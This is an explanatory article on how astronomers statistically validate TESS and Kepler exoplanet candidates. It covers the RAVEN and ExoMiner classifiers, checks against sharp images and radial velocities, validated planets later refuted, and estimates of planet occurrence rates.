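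RAVEN takes the lowest of these probabilities as the overall probability that the candidate is a planet. This is an upper limit, because each comparison considers only one alternative. In an extreme case, where a planet is nine times as likely as each of seven alternatives, every comparison gives 90%, but the overall probability is only 9 ÷ (9 + 7), or 56%. The difference is small if one alternative is much more likely than the rest or if all the probabilities are very close to 100%. The programs vespa and TRICERATOPS avoid this overestimate by adding together the probabilities of all the false positive explanations.

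### What simulated examples can miss

Simulation solves two problems with the 2020 system. It supplies enough examples, even of rare types of false positive, and every label is correct because the software generated each example as a known type. The classifiers therefore no longer depend on vespa's results. Avoiding existing labels is especially useful for TESS, because its labels are less reliable than Kepler's, according to *ExoMiner++ on TESS with Transfer Learning from Kepler* (Valizadegan, Martinho and colleagues, 2025).

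RAVEN can learn only about the kinds of system that the team simulated. Its training set includes binaries for which the search reported the wrong period, such as twice or half the true one, but no planets with this error. Cui and colleagues therefore inspected the accepted candidates by eye and removed 60 of the 1,361 because their periods were clearly wrong.

In the second part of their *Demographics* study, Cui, Armstrong and colleagues (2026) found that RAVEN also accepts far fewer planets above 16 Earth radii, partly because its training set has none that large. The classifiers tend to label such signals as eclipsing binaries. This is often correct, since most objects of that size are small stars or brown dwarfs, but RAVEN will also reject some unusually large planets.

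RAVEN is also more likely to reject some planets within the simulated range. Large planets on longer orbits can look like eclipsing binaries, and small planets on short orbits can produce signals like those of background binaries or neighbouring stars. Cui and colleagues can correct for these losses when they estimate how common planets are, because they know what fraction of the simulated planets RAVEN accepts. The accuracy of the correction depends on the accuracy of the simulation. For instance, the first study did not simulate the Gaia measurements that RAVEN uses to exclude likely binaries, but the second did.

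Valizadegan and colleagues warned more generally in *ExoMiner* that synthetic training data may make a classifier worse, because it is hard to ensure that simulated planets, stars and instrumental effects resemble the real ones closely enough. RAVEN partly avoids this problem by adding simulated dips to real light curves. However, the simulated systems still depend on assumptions about how often stars have companions, how elongated their orbits are, and how the properties of planets vary. Only a comparison with real planets and false positives can test those assumptions.

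### ExoMiner

Valizadegan and colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center trained ExoMiner, a deep neural network, entirely on real signals. A deep neural network is a classifier made of many layers of simple calculations. They modelled ExoMiner on how experts assess a candidate. For each signal, NASA's software produces a one-page report of graphs and test results, which an expert checks for signs of a false positive. ExoMiner has separate branches for the different graphs in the report.

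ExoMiner's structure follows the experts' reasoning. To look for an eclipsing binary, for example, an expert compares alternate dips. ExoMiner processes the two sets of dips in the same way, then subtracts one result from the other so any difference stands out. Other branches test for a second eclipse, or for a shift in the centre of the light that would point to another star.

The team trained and tested ExoMiner on 30,609 Kepler signals, of which 2,291 were planets. They kept all the signals from each star in the same part of the data, so that ExoMiner was not tested on stars it had trained on. At a precision of 99%, ExoMiner found 93.6% of the planets, compared with 76.3% for the 2020 Gaussian process. The test probably favoured ExoMiner somewhat, because 24,779 of the signals were noise or other non-transit effects, and the 2020 team had trained on only a small sample of these.

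Valizadegan and colleagues also checked scores above 0.99, which matter most for validation. Before any adjustment for priors, 0.3% of the signals that ExoMiner scored that highly were false positives, compared with 0.9% for the Gaussian process and 2.1% for the 2020 random forest. The 50 planets from 2020 had to pass all four classifiers and vespa, so these rates do not discredit them.

ExoMiner uses the same priors and formula as the 2020 system. Applying these raised the share of planets with scores above 0.99 from 66% to 75%, with no loss of precision. The team then ran ExoMiner on 1,922 Kepler candidates without a firm classification in their dataset, and it gave 368 a probability above 99% of being planets. Other studies had already validated 47 of these, and the team set aside 20 more because their signals were weak, which left 301 new planets.

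The 47 included 46 of the 50 planets from the 2020 study. The agreement is encouraging for both methods, but they are not fully independent because they were trained on many of the same labelled signals.

The two teams disagreed about whether candidates should also have to pass vespa to be validated. Valizadegan and colleagues found that 446 of 2,409 signals with a vespa false positive probability below 1% were false positives, so they saw no benefit in requiring it. (As in the 2020 comparison, this figure does not include the additional tests that Morton and colleagues required.) Their decision affected several of the 33 candidates that the 2020 team had held back, including KOI-92.01, which has about three times the Earth's radius and a period of 66 days. All four of the 2020 classifiers had accepted it, but vespa gave it a 19% chance of being a false positive. Valizadegan and colleagues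 used ExoMiner to validate it as Kepler-1709 b.

Because ExoMiner follows the experts' checks, astronomers can also examine why it rejected a signal. ExoMiner's team removed the input to one branch at a time and recorded which removal changed the score most. For false positives caused by other stars, the result matched the reason recorded in Kepler's catalogue 79% of the time. RAVEN's separate comparisons offer similar information, since a low probability in one of them points to a likely cause.

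The checks can also lead the network to a wrong result. ExoMiner gave one known planet a score of only 0.35, mainly because its light curve appeared to show a second eclipse. A hot giant planet can cause a real but shallow second dip when it passes behind its star, which blocks the planet's light.

A later version also uses other signals from the same star. Valizadegan, Martinho and colleagues (2023), in *Multiplicity Boost Of Transit Signal Classifiers*, first tried Lissauer and colleagues' statistical argument for stars with several candidates. For the final Kepler catalogue, it predicted about 96 false positives among these stars, but astronomers had identified only 72. The team therefore trained a simple classifier to adjust each score based on how many known planets, false positives and unclassified signals the star had. They validated 69 more planets this way.

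### ExoMiner and TESS

The NASA team again used real examples to train ExoMiner++, its model for TESS, which Valizadegan and colleagues introduced in 2025. The model learns first from Kepler's more reliable labels and then from those of TESS, a technique called transfer learning. It classified 147,568 unlabelled signals from the stars that TESS observes every two minutes, and rated 7,330 of them as planet candidates. Many were repeated detections of the same object in different sectors. Of 2,506 objects that were still candidates on the official TESS list, ExoMiner++ kept 1,797 (72%) as candidates. The team offered these results to help astronomers choose which candidates to observe further, and did not use them to validate planets.

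*ExoMiner++ 2.0* (Martinho, Valizadegan and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to full-frame images, the type of data RAVEN uses. Because TESS's pixels are so large, the network needed better information about neighbouring stars. The previous version could detect a shift in the source of the light but had no data on which other stars were nearby. The new version receives a small map of their positions and brightnesses, excluding any star too faint to have caused the dip.

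The network is trained on signals that astronomers have already identified, with known brown dwarfs labeled as false positives. The training set therefore includes at least some objects that vespa could not distinguish from giant planets. The 2020 classifier also had difficulty identifying brown dwarfs. It gave three of them an average planet probability of 91%, although this was too low for validation.

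Martinho and colleagues report that ExoMiner++ 2.0 scored about 0.95 on a measure that combines precision and recall over all possible thresholds, where 1 is perfect. This score cannot be compared directly with RAVEN's precision of over 99%, because ExoMiner++ 2.0 was tested on real signals with imperfect labels, while RAVEN was tested on simulated planets and an equal number of false positives.

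## What the search of 2.2 million stars produced

RAVEN produced 2,170 vetted candidates, about one for every thousand stars searched. The two *Demographics* studies, which used the same TESS data as the catalogue, describe much of the selection in detail. The second study takes the measured properties of each transit directly from the catalogue.

### Choosing the stars

NASA's Science Processing Operations Center turns the full-frame images into a brightness record for each star it selects. Most of these stars are brighter than magnitude 13.5, but the centre adds some fainter ones of special interest, which makes the selection slightly uneven. To reduce this, the Warwick team kept only stars brighter than magnitude 14 in Gaia's measurements. Cui and colleagues consider the result close to a uniform sample of bright stars.

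The team also required a reliable distance for each star and removed giants. A giant 10 times as wide as the Sun has 100 times the area, so a planet crossing it causes a dip in brightness only 1% as deep as if it crossed the Sun.

For the *Demographics* studies, Cui and colleagues kept only FGK stars, which have surface temperatures between 3,900 and 7,300 K. The Sun, at about 5,800 K, is a G star. This left 2,097,359 stars, roughly 95% of the number searched for the catalogue.

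A brightness limit favours luminous stars, because they remain bright enough at greater distances. The sample therefore has more than three times as many F stars as K stars, which are cooler and dimmer, and most of its K stars are near the hot end of their range. Red dwarfs, which are dimmer still, dominate the Sun's neighbourhood. Of the 331,312 objects within 100 parsecs (326 light-years) in Gaia's nearby-star catalogue, only 56,197 met the team's definition of an FGK star.

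### From signals to candidates

With up to five signals per star, the FGK stars alone could produce almost 10.5 million signals. Most are noise, and simple tests remove many of them before RAVEN's classifiers assess the rest.

One test compared the signal with the results for all the other periods the program tried on the same star. The signal had to exceed their average by more than seven times their typical scatter. Another compared the depth of the dip in different sectors. A planet should block nearly the same fraction of the light each time, so the team rejected a signal if its depth in any sector differed from the average by more than 50%. They also rejected it if the depth in any sector was below 0.02%.

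For the signals that remain, RAVEN also checks how well Gaia's measurements of the star's position over time fit the path expected of a single star. An unseen companion makes the star wobble, which worsens the fit. If the fit is good, RAVEN lowers the priors for a planet around an unseen companion and for an eclipsing binary bound to the target, and if it is poor, RAVEN raises them. A candidate is therefore more likely to pass if its star shows no sign of a companion.

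Cui and colleagues removed the 60 signals with clearly wrong periods, which left the first *Demographics* study with 1,301 candidates between 2 and 20 times the Earth's radius. Some of the 60 may be real planets, but their wrong periods would have distorted the statistics.

These 1,301 candidates are a different selection from the catalogue's 2,170, because they cover only FGK stars and a limited range of planet sizes. Validation is stricter still, and the 118 newly validated planets are only about 5% of the catalogue's vetted candidates.

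### What kinds of candidates RAVEN found

Cui and colleagues divided the 1,301 candidates by type of star:

| Star type | Temperature (K) | Stars searched | Candidates | Candidates per 10,000 stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 6,000–7,300 | 900,411 | 340 | 3.8 |
| G | 5,300–6,000 | 914,851 | 628 | 6.9 |
| K | 3,900–5,300 | 282,097 | 333 | 11.8 |

The search found about three times as many candidates per star around K stars as around F stars. Much of the difference arises because K stars are smaller. A planet dims a star with 0.7 times the Sun's radius about twice as much as it would dim the Sun, so its transits are easier to detect. After correcting for missed planets, Cui and colleagues found no significant difference between F and K stars in the total number of planets per star.

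Large planets are also overrepresented. Hot Jupiters, which the team defined as planets of 8 to 20 Earth radii with orbital periods of 0.8 to 10 days, account for 432 of the 1,301 candidates, or about a third. The team's corrected estimate is that they make up about 4% of the planets in the range the study covered.

Another 108 candidates are in the Neptunian desert, the range of very short orbital periods in which Neptune-sized planets are rare. These are valuable because astronomers have few examples to help explain why the desert exists. They also need especially careful checking, because even a few false positives can make up a large share of the apparent planets where real ones are rare.

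The team also searched 48,622 FGK stars within 100 parsecs and found 125 candidates. That is about 26 per 10,000 stars, four times the rate in the main sample. The nearby stars generally appear brighter, which makes transits easier to detect, and a larger share of them are K stars. Their brightness also makes them better targets for measuring a planet's mass.

### What "new" means

RAVEN newly validated 118 planets. Of these, 87 were already listed as candidates, and RAVEN found the signals of the other 31.

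TESS had recorded the dips in starlight caused by all 118 planets by 2022, and the data were public. Earlier searches had either missed the 31 newly discovered planets or not put them forward as candidates.

Previously unlisted signals make up nearly half of the vetted candidates but only about a quarter of the newly validated planets. One likely reason is that earlier searches had already found many of the clearest signals, leaving weaker ones that are harder to validate.

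The validated planets include TOI-1732 b, TOI-2200 b, TOI-2453 b, TOI-4030 b, TOI-5159 b and TOI-5486 b. The prefix "TOI" stands for TESS Object of Interest and means that these signals were on the official list. Collier and colleagues included all six in their study of how sharp images affect validation. They had selected only objects still listed as candidates, and later found that Lafarga and colleagues had validated these six. All are smaller than 8 Earth radii, below the size at which a planet is easily confused with a brown dwarf.

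Five of the six also had sharp images from earlier follow-up work, which the 31 previously unlisted planets lacked. Being on the official list helps because a worldwide follow-up programme uses it to choose targets.

### Planets the search could not find

The search could find only a small fraction of the planets around its stars. Cui and colleagues estimate about 9.4 planets per 100 FGK stars in the range of periods and sizes they studied. At that rate, their 2.1 million stars should have almost 200,000 such planets, and the 1,301 candidates are less than 1% of that number.

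Most of the missing planets never transit as seen from Earth. For a circular orbit, the chance that a planet transits is approximately

probability of a transit = star radius ÷ distance between planet and star

For a star like the Sun, the chance that a planet transits is about 24% at a period of one day, 11% at three days, 4% at 16 days and 0.5% for an orbit like the Earth's. Even if the chance were 4% for every planet in the sample, almost 8,000 of the 200,000 would transit, about six times as many as the search found.

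Many of the others are too small. The shallowest dip that Cui and colleagues simulated was 0.03%. To cause a dip that deep, a planet must have at least about 1.9 times the Earth's radius if its star is the size of the Sun. The minimum is 1.3 Earth radii for a star with 0.7 times the Sun's radius, and 2.6 for a star with 1.4 times the Sun's radius. An Earth-sized planet would be far below the limit for a Sun-like star, however short its orbit.

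Collier and colleagues validated some planets outside these limits. They used data from every sector in which TESS had observed each star, with measurements taken every two minutes where available. Of their 64 newly validated planets, 11 have periods longer than RAVEN's limit of 16 days, including TOI-786 c, which orbits every 38.6 days. TOI-6662 b has a period of just seven hours, which is below RAVEN's lower limit.

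Others have suitable periods but very shallow transits. TOI-6729 b orbits every 3.9 days and has 1.6 times Earth's radius, but blocks only about 0.006% of its star's light. This is less than a third of the minimum depth that RAVEN's search required in each sector.

RAVEN's search also excluded TESS data from after Sector 55, which Cui and colleagues say would be straightforward to add. More transits of the same planet would make weak signals easier to distinguish from noise, and the newer, more frequent images would show the shape of short transits more clearly.

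### The candidates since March 2026

Other astronomers have begun to examine individually a few of the more than 2,000 planets and candidates on RAVEN's list. All six planets in the study by Collier and colleagues passed validation again with TRICERATOPS, and Escolà-Rodrigo marginally validated TOI-7721.01.

Results for candidates on the official TESS list suggest that many of the rest will remain uncertain for some time. Collier and colleagues calculated false positive probabilities for 443 listed candidates that had passed their initial checks. Of these, 133 met the limits for validation and 72 were probably signals from neighbouring stars. The other 238, more than half, remained undecided, with 92 classed as possible planets and 146 fitting none of the team's categories.

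Of the 133 candidates that met the limits, the team rejected 13 because of evidence for a companion star and set aside another 40 after further checks. It set aside 23 of those 40 because other groups were already working on the same objects. Twelve of the 40 were in the Neptunian desert, which shows how much interest these unusual planets attract.

RAVEN candidates that were not listed before 2026 start without sharp images, which may make them particularly hard to validate. Collier and colleagues validated 26% of the candidates that had such images, but only 7% of those without them. Part of this gap may arise because astronomers tend to observe bright or promising candidates first.

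The survey has had a quicker effect on studies of planets as a population, which can use candidates without determining whether each one is a planet. Castro-González (2026), in *The Neptunian ridge through the lens of TESS*, used the team's published occurrence rates to look for an excess of planets just outside the Neptunian desert. Cui and Armstrong (2026) dispute the result in *The Neptunian ridge depends on the choice of linear or logarithmic period*. They estimate that settling the question would take about four times as many candidates between 6 and 8 Earth radii as the survey has found. Further TESS observations and PLATO, a European planet-hunting telescope, could supply them.

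## Independent checks on validated planets

A false positive probability depends on the data and assumptions behind it, so astronomers test validated planets in other ways. One is to repeat the calculation with a different program. Collier and colleagues did this with TRICERATOPS for hundreds of TESS candidates, and six of RAVEN's 118 planets were among those that passed. A stronger test is to measure the mass of the transiting object. Such measurements have shown that three objects validated as planets in data from K2, Kepler's second mission, are stars.

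### Validation without sharp images

The Earth's atmosphere blurs starlight, which can hide a companion close to the target star. Observers correct the blurring as it happens with adaptive optics, or combine thousands of very short exposures into a sharp image. From the image they derive a contrast curve, which gives the faintest companion the image would have revealed at each distance from the star. For example, an image of TOI-248 from one of the Gemini telescopes would have revealed a companion half an arcsecond away that was up to 360 times fainter than the star.

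Of the 443 candidates in the study, 264 had a contrast curve. Collier and colleagues ran the calculation for these candidates with and without the curve, keeping everything else the same. With the curves, 68 candidates passed validation. Without the curves, 19 of those 68 passed. The other 49 (72%) dropped to "possible planets", and none was reclassified as a likely signal from a neighbouring star.

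The pass rate for imaged candidates therefore fell from 26% to 7%, about the same as for candidates that had no image. This suggests that the images explain most of the difference between the two groups.

The effect depends strongly on the planet's size:

| Planet radius (Earth radii) | Validated with an image | Failed without it |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.7 | 22 | 22 |
| 1.7 to 4 | 40 | 25 |
| Above 4 | 6 | 2 |

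Small planets cause shallow dips, which a hidden star can easily mimic. If an unseen companion supplies 2% of the light, a planet that blocks 1% of the companion's light would cause a total dip of 0.02%, about the same as a planet of 1.5 Earth radii crossing the Sun. A dip of 0.5%, about that of a planet of 8 Earth radii, would require blocking 25% of the companion's light, which almost no planet could do.

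Collier and colleagues also worked out which explanations the images had made less likely. For each of the 49 planets, they reset one group of explanations to its probability without the image and kept the image's effect on the rest. All 49 planets failed again when the reset group was explanations that involve a companion bound to the target, but none failed when it was those that involve unrelated background stars. A typical image shrinks the area where a background star could go undetected by a factor of about 50, but such a star was already very unlikely to be causing the dip.

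Most of the false positive probability (FPP) that the images removed came from the possibility that the planet orbits an unseen companion star. TOI-4324 b, a planet of 1.2 Earth radii, had an FPP of 13% without its image and less than one in a hundred million with it. Almost all of the 13% came from this possibility. The main doubt in these cases is therefore which star the planet orbits, and so how large it is, rather than whether it exists.

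*Validation of Kepler's Multiple Planet Candidates. II* considers separately whether an object is a planet and which star it orbits. It reports confidence that more than 99% of the objects it validated were planets, but less certainty about the stars, with all of a system's validated planets expected to orbit the assigned star in "well over 90%" of cases.

Sharp images cannot reveal every companion. At 100 parsecs, a typical limit of 0.3 arcseconds corresponds to 30 times the Earth–Sun distance, and many stars have companions closer than that. Collier and colleagues estimate that images twice as sharp would rule out only about a fifth of the remaining unseen companions, and images ten times as sharp about half.

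### The six RAVEN planets

The study gives these false positive probabilities for the six planets that Lafarga and colleagues had already validated with RAVEN:

| Planet | FPP with image | FPP without image | Below 1.5% without image? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOI-1732 b | 0.08% | 0.98% | Yes |
| TOI-2200 b | No image available | 0.0009% | Yes |
| TOI-2453 b | 0.04% | 3.1% | No |
| TOI-4030 b | 0.13% | 2.5% | No |
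| TOI-5159 b | 0.06% | 4.9% | No |
| TOI-5486 b | 0.008% | 0.82% | Yes |

These results support RAVEN's classification of all six. TRICERATOPS uses physical models of transits and eclipses, while RAVEN uses trained classifiers. Collier and colleagues also gave TRICERATOPS sharp images and, where they could, more frequent brightness measurements than RAVEN used. But the two methods are not fully independent, because both rely on TESS for the transits and on Gaia for information about the stars.

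Three of the six would have failed validation without their images, but that would not have shown they were false positives. An FPP of 4.9% still means a 95% chance that a planet crosses the target star. Without the images, the six FPPs add up to 0.12, so TRICERATOPS would have predicted only about a one-in-eight chance that any of them was a false positive. With the images, the sum falls to 0.003.

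*A CNN search for ultra-short-period planets in TESS* (2026) likewise reports that two of its candidates cannot yet be validated but are "not demonstrated false positives". Neither had sharp images, so the possibility of an unseen companion dominated their FPPs. The study also independently validated TOI-6662 b, which Collier and colleagues could validate only with an image that reduced its FPP from 2.6% to almost zero.

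Small changes can also move a candidate across the threshold. When Collier and colleagues recalculated the FPPs with slightly refined orbital periods and transit times, eight candidates that had passed now narrowly failed. The team left them out of its catalogue but still considers them likely planets.

The six successes do not give an error rate for the other 112 planets. Collier and colleagues identify RAVEN's planets only among those that passed, so readers cannot tell how many others, if any, the team tested without success. The six are also not a random sample, because the team chose candidates from the official TESS list with an emphasis on small planets, bright stars and the Neptunian desert. Even a random sample of six would be too small to estimate the error rate precisely. If 39% of RAVEN's validations were wrong, six chosen at random would still all be right about 5% of the time.

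### How RAVEN deals with unseen companions

RAVEN had no sharp images of the stars hosting the 31 previously unlisted planets, so it relied on simulated companions and on Gaia's measurements of each star's motion. These measurements can reveal some companions too close to the target star for a sharp image to separate, but they flag only a fraction of close companions, as Collier and colleagues note.

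TOI 864.01 shows that the Gaia check can miss a companion. The TESS candidate's signal repeated every 0.52 days and passed the routine tests, including the one based on Gaia. TRICERATOPS gave it a false positive probability (FPP) of 25%, too high for validation but low enough to keep it as a possible planet. Observers then found a companion only 0.04 arcseconds from the target. *Vetting and False Positive Analysis of TOI 864.01* (2026) concludes that the companion is probably an eclipsing binary.

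It is therefore uncertain how many of the 31 planets would pass TRICERATOPS today. RAVEN's depth limit helps, because it excludes planets below about 1.9 Earth radii around stars like the Sun. In Collier and colleagues' test, all the planets below 1.7 Earth radii needed an image, but so did most of those between 1.7 and 4 Earth radii. Sharp images of the 31 stars would be a fairly quick way to test RAVEN's treatment of companions, and would also show whether extra light has made any of the planets look too small.

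### Validated planets that were really stars

K2-51 b, K2-67 b and K2-76 b were validated as planets from Kepler's second mission, with reported FPPs of about 0.1% for the first two and 0.01% for K2-76 b. *Three statistically validated K2 transiting warm Jupiter exoplanets confirmed as low-mass stars* (Shporer, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) reports radial velocity measurements of all three, which gave masses of 0.146, 0.161 and 0.094 times the Sun's. The lightest has about 99 times Jupiter's mass, just enough to burn hydrogen as a star does.

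Shporer and colleagues traced the errors to several causes. For K2-51 and K2-67, the original calculation used a radius for the host star that was 20% too small, which made the transiting objects seem too small as well. The stellar model visibly failed to fit the data, so the team suspects poor brightness measurements with underestimated uncertainties. For K2-51, the measured ratio of the object's radius to the star's was also too low. Together, the two errors made an object of about 19 Earth radii seem to have only 13, a normal size for a giant planet.

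The original team had also missed a second eclipse. All three binaries have elongated orbits, so the second eclipse does not have to fall halfway between the main ones or last as long as they do. The team had searched the whole orbit but assumed that both eclipses lasted equally long. In K2-67, the second eclipse should last about 1.7 times as long as the first. Shporer and colleagues found a weak signal of it, 0.056% deep, which is at least 10 times the depth a planet or brown dwarf would cause.

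K2-76 was harder to recognise because the small star has 0.89 times Jupiter's radius, a normal size for a giant planet, and even Shporer and colleagues could not detect its second eclipse. They found that the earlier team had reported twice the true orbital period, which may have affected the calculation. But with an accurate size and period, the star would still have looked like a planet.

Radial velocities clearly distinguished the three small stars from planets. The stars pull their hosts back and forth at 8.7 to 12.5 kilometres per second, and the observers needed a precision of only about 0.1 kilometres per second to detect this motion.

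Other teams responded by not validating large objects. *60 Validated Planets from K2 Campaigns 5-8* (2018) excluded every candidate above 10 Earth radii, even those with low false positive probabilities, although its authors expected many of them to be giant planets. *Validation of Kepler's Multiple Planet Candidates. II* had already set a limit of 9 Earth radii, the minimum size of stars and brown dwarfs. The largest planet Collier and colleagues validated has a radius 7.8 times Earth's. All six RAVEN planets they tested are also smaller than 8 Earth radii, so the agreement between their results and RAVEN's does not show how well RAVEN separates giant planets from small stars.

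### Errors in the size of the star

Gaia's distances later revealed similar errors in Kepler's catalogue. Astronomers estimate a star's radius partly from its brightness and distance, so a star that is farther away than they thought must be larger. In *Revisiting Kepler Transiting Systems*, Niraula, Shporer and colleagues (2022) compared the original radii of Kepler's planet-hosting stars with newer values based largely on Gaia. The two values differed by more than a factor of two for about 3.5% of the stars, mostly because Kepler's catalogue had underestimated the distances.

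The new radii showed that three validated planets were too large to be planets:

| Object | Star's radius, old and new (Sun = 1) | New radius of the transiting object (Jupiter = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Kepler-854 b | 1.25, 2.56 | 3.0 |
| Kepler-840 b | 1.06, 1.73 | 2.5 |
| Kepler-699 b | 0.78, 1.71 | 2.8 |

Niraula and colleagues found further evidence in the light curves of the first two. The gravity of a close, massive companion stretches a star slightly, so the star looks brighter from the side than from the end. This effect changes Kepler-854's brightness by about 0.35%, far more than a planet could cause. The team used the size of the variation to estimate the companion's mass at roughly 100 to 240 Jupiter masses, depending on the mass of the main star.

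Kepler-840 has a second eclipse 0.1% deep. A planet would have to reflect more light than it receives to cause this by reflection alone, so the object must be producing light itself. The team also doubted a fourth planet, Kepler-747 b, after the estimate of its star's radius increased fourfold, but could not rule it out from the planet's size alone.

RAVEN should be less prone to these errors because the Warwick team selected stars that Gaia had measured well. The short orbital periods it covers also help somewhat, because tides tend to make close orbits circular, which makes a second eclipse easier to find. But two of the three stars found by Shporer and colleagues have orbital periods of 12 and 13 days, within RAVEN's range, and their orbits are still clearly elongated.

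### A small planet that was not there

The stars described so far were mistaken for giant planets. K2-256 b was validated as a planet of only 2.6 Earth radii with a period of 5.5 days, but it turned out not to exist.

*Ephemeris Matching Reveals False Positive Validated and Candidate Planets* (Lehmann and Vanderburg, 2024) compared the periods and transit times of K2 candidates with those of 12,322 periodic signals. If two unrelated stars seem to dim at the same times and with the same period, light or an electronic signal from one has probably contaminated the measurement of the other. Lehmann and Vanderburg considered a match significant if the periods agreed to about 0.3% and the transit times to within 5% of an orbit. They then checked whether the positions of the two stars on the detector made contamination plausible, and compared the shapes of the dips.

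This exposed 43 false positives among K2's candidates, including K2-256 b. The dips attributed to K2-256 b came from an eclipsing binary 78 arcseconds away that is about 50 times as bright as K2-256. Some of the binary's light had scattered into the measurement, even though the two are nearly 20 Kepler pixels apart. The dip was about 0.1% deep when Lehmann and Vanderburg measured the star's light over a large area but much shallower or absent when they used a smaller one, which would not happen with a real transit of K2-256.

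*Refutation of K2-256b and Rejection of 130 Unconfirmed Transiting Planet Candidates* (2023) had reached the same conclusion independently, using Gaia's observations of the binary. It also lists three other validated K2 planets, K2-78 b, K2-82 b and K2-92 b, whose signals came from nearby eclipsing binaries.

The original validation of K2-256 b used vespa, which does not consider stars this far from the target. Lehmann and Vanderburg name RAVEN and TRICERATOPS among the newer programs that do consider nearby stars, so both should be better at catching this kind of error. Matching periods and times across the TESS catalogue would be a useful extra test because it does not depend on simulated examples or priors. TESS's full-frame images make this matching easier than it was with K2, which missed many eclipsing binaries because its telescope could send down data for only a small part of its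 field of view.

### Why giant candidates have a higher error rate

Errors are much more common among candidates that have not been validated. In *SOPHIE velocimetry of Kepler transit candidates*, Santerne, Díaz and colleagues (2012) selected 46 Kepler candidates with dips deeper than 0.4% and periods under 25 days. Around a star like the Sun, a planet causing such a dip would have a radius at least 7 times Earth's. The team used radial velocities from the SOPHIE instrument in France and published results to identify what the candidates were.

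Twenty were planets, five were eclipsing binaries, two were brown dwarfs, and six were binaries whose light mixed with that of another star. The remaining 13 were unresolved. The team was confident that none of these was a simple binary, so it assumed that they divided between planets and blended binaries in the same proportion as the solved cases, 20 to 6. That adds three false positives:

(5 + 2 + 6 + 3) ÷ 46 ≈ 35%

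The rate could be from 28% to 57%, depending on the unresolved cases. For periods under 10 days it was 18%, because giant planets, unlike binaries, are especially common at periods of around three days.

An earlier calculation had given an FPP below 10% for about 90% of Kepler's candidates. The difference is partly because that calculation left out simple eclipsing binaries, on the assumption that a careful look at the light curve would reveal them. But two of the binaries that Santerne and colleagues found, KOI-419 and KOI-698, show only one of their two eclipses. A revised calculation that included simple binaries gave much higher FPPs for most of the false positives in the sample.

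The 35% false-positive rate found by Santerne and colleagues does not apply to RAVEN's 118 planets, because it describes large candidates that had passed Kepler's basic checks, and validation is meant to remove the kinds of false positive they found. The rate is somewhat more relevant to the 432 hot Jupiter candidates in the first *Demographics* study, most of which are not validated. These candidates passed RAVEN's 90% limit in every comparison, so their error rate should be lower than that of Kepler's unvalidated giants, but only follow-up observations can show by how much.

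### What images and radial velocities each miss

A transiting object can be a star even when sharp images show no companion. Lillo-Box, Barrado and colleagues (2015), in *Eclipsing binaries and fast rotators in the Kepler sample*, measured radial velocities for five Kepler objects with no companions visible in such images. Each had an estimated 96% to 99.99% chance of having no hidden background star, yet all five were eclipsing binaries. In KOI-686, for example, the transiting object has at least 0.089 times the Sun's mass. The images had correctly shown no extra star nearby, but the target itself was a binary whose stars were too close together to separate.

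Radial velocity measurements can miss blended binaries. Santerne and colleagues took 12 such measurements of KOI-197 and found no significant motion, which limited any companion in the observed orbit to 0.27 Jupiter masses. This result is consistent with either a planet like Saturn or a faint eclipsing binary hidden by the light of a bright, steady star. Santerne's team recommended a sharp image to help decide between the two.

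Checking for stellar companions should be practical for most of the 118 planets. Santerne and colleagues used a 1.93-metre telescope and could observe stars as faint as magnitude 14.7, which is fainter than the limit of RAVEN's sample. They needed only two measurements to show that KOI-607.01 was a star of about 0.11 solar masses.

A few measurements may not give an accurate mass. For KOI-340, Santerne and colleagues assumed a circular orbit and estimated a companion of 0.70 solar masses from two measurements. Lillo-Box and colleagues observed more of the orbit, found that it was strongly elongated, and reduced the estimate to 0.21 solar masses, which is still too high for a planet.

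### How many of the 118 could be wrong

The expected number of false positives in a catalogue is the sum of the individual FPPs. If each of the 118 planets has an FPP below the usual 1% threshold, the expected number is less than

118 × 0.01 = 1.18

Many of the false positive probabilities may be well below the threshold. For example, the 80 planets in Collier and colleagues' final sample have a median of 0.06%.

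The expected number of false positives is about one, but the actual number could be zero or several. If every FPP were exactly 1% and the errors were independent, there would be a 31% chance that all 118 were planets and about a 3% chance of four or more errors. If a flaw affected many planets in the same way while the probabilities were still correct on average, the expected number would stay the same, but both zero errors and a large number of errors would be more likely.

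The number of false positives could be higher because RAVEN's overall probability that each candidate is a planet is only an upper limit. If a planet were 99 times as likely as each of seven false positive explanations, every comparison would give 99%, but the combined false positive probability would be 7 ÷ (99 + 7), or 6.6%. In the extreme case where this applied to all 118 planets, about eight would be false positives.

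The calculation also requires the probabilities to be calibrated, and the K2 cases show that they may not be. The reported FPPs of K2-51 b, K2-67 b and K2-76 b add up to only about 0.002, yet all three were stars. The formula did not account for the possibility that the estimate of a star's radius was wrong by more than its stated uncertainty, or that the search had missed a second eclipse.

K2's record gives a rough idea of how often such errors occur. The seven refuted planets mentioned here are at most about 1.4% of the mission's confirmed planets, which number over 500 by Lehmann and Vanderburg's count. The same rate would mean one or two errors among RAVEN's 118. K2's true rate could be higher, because nobody has measured the masses of many of its validated planets. RAVEN's rate could be lower, because it has better stellar radii and includes neighbouring stars in its analysis, or higher,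 because TESS's large pixels mix the light of more stars.

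## How common close-in planets are

One or two false positives among the 118 planets would barely change estimates of how common close-in planets are, because those estimates use the 1,301 candidates in the first *Demographics* study. The estimates also depend heavily on how well astronomers know what the search missed.

The result is an occurrence rate, the average number of planets per star within a given range of sizes and orbital periods. A star with three such planets adds three to the count, so at a rate of 10 planets per 100 stars, fewer than 10% of stars may have one.

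### From a catalogue to a rate

Suppose a survey finds 10 planets among 100,000 stars. Dividing one number by the other gives 0.01%, which is far too low. If only 10% of such orbits cross the star as seen from Earth, and the search detects half of the transits, the rate is

10 ÷ (100,000 × 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.2%

If one of the 10 is a false positive, the rate drops to 0.18%. The small number of planets adds a larger uncertainty. A count of 10 typically varies by about 3, so the rate could easily be 0.14% or 0.26%.

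Real surveys need a separate calculation for each kind of planet, because large planets on short orbits are much easier to find than small ones on long orbits. In *Planet Occurrence within 0.25 AU of Solar-type Stars from Kepler*, Howard, Marcy and colleagues (2011) divided the planets into narrow ranges of radius and orbital period. For each planet, they counted only the stars around which its transits would have produced a signal more than 10 times the noise.

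Other studies give each planet a weight to account for similar planets that were not detected. *Mapping the exo-Neptunian landscape* (Castro-González, Bourrier and colleagues, 2024) lists these weights for Kepler's final catalogue. The first object counts as 8.26 planets, which is 7.98 (the correction for similar planets that do not transit) multiplied by 1.035 (the correction for transits that Kepler would have missed).

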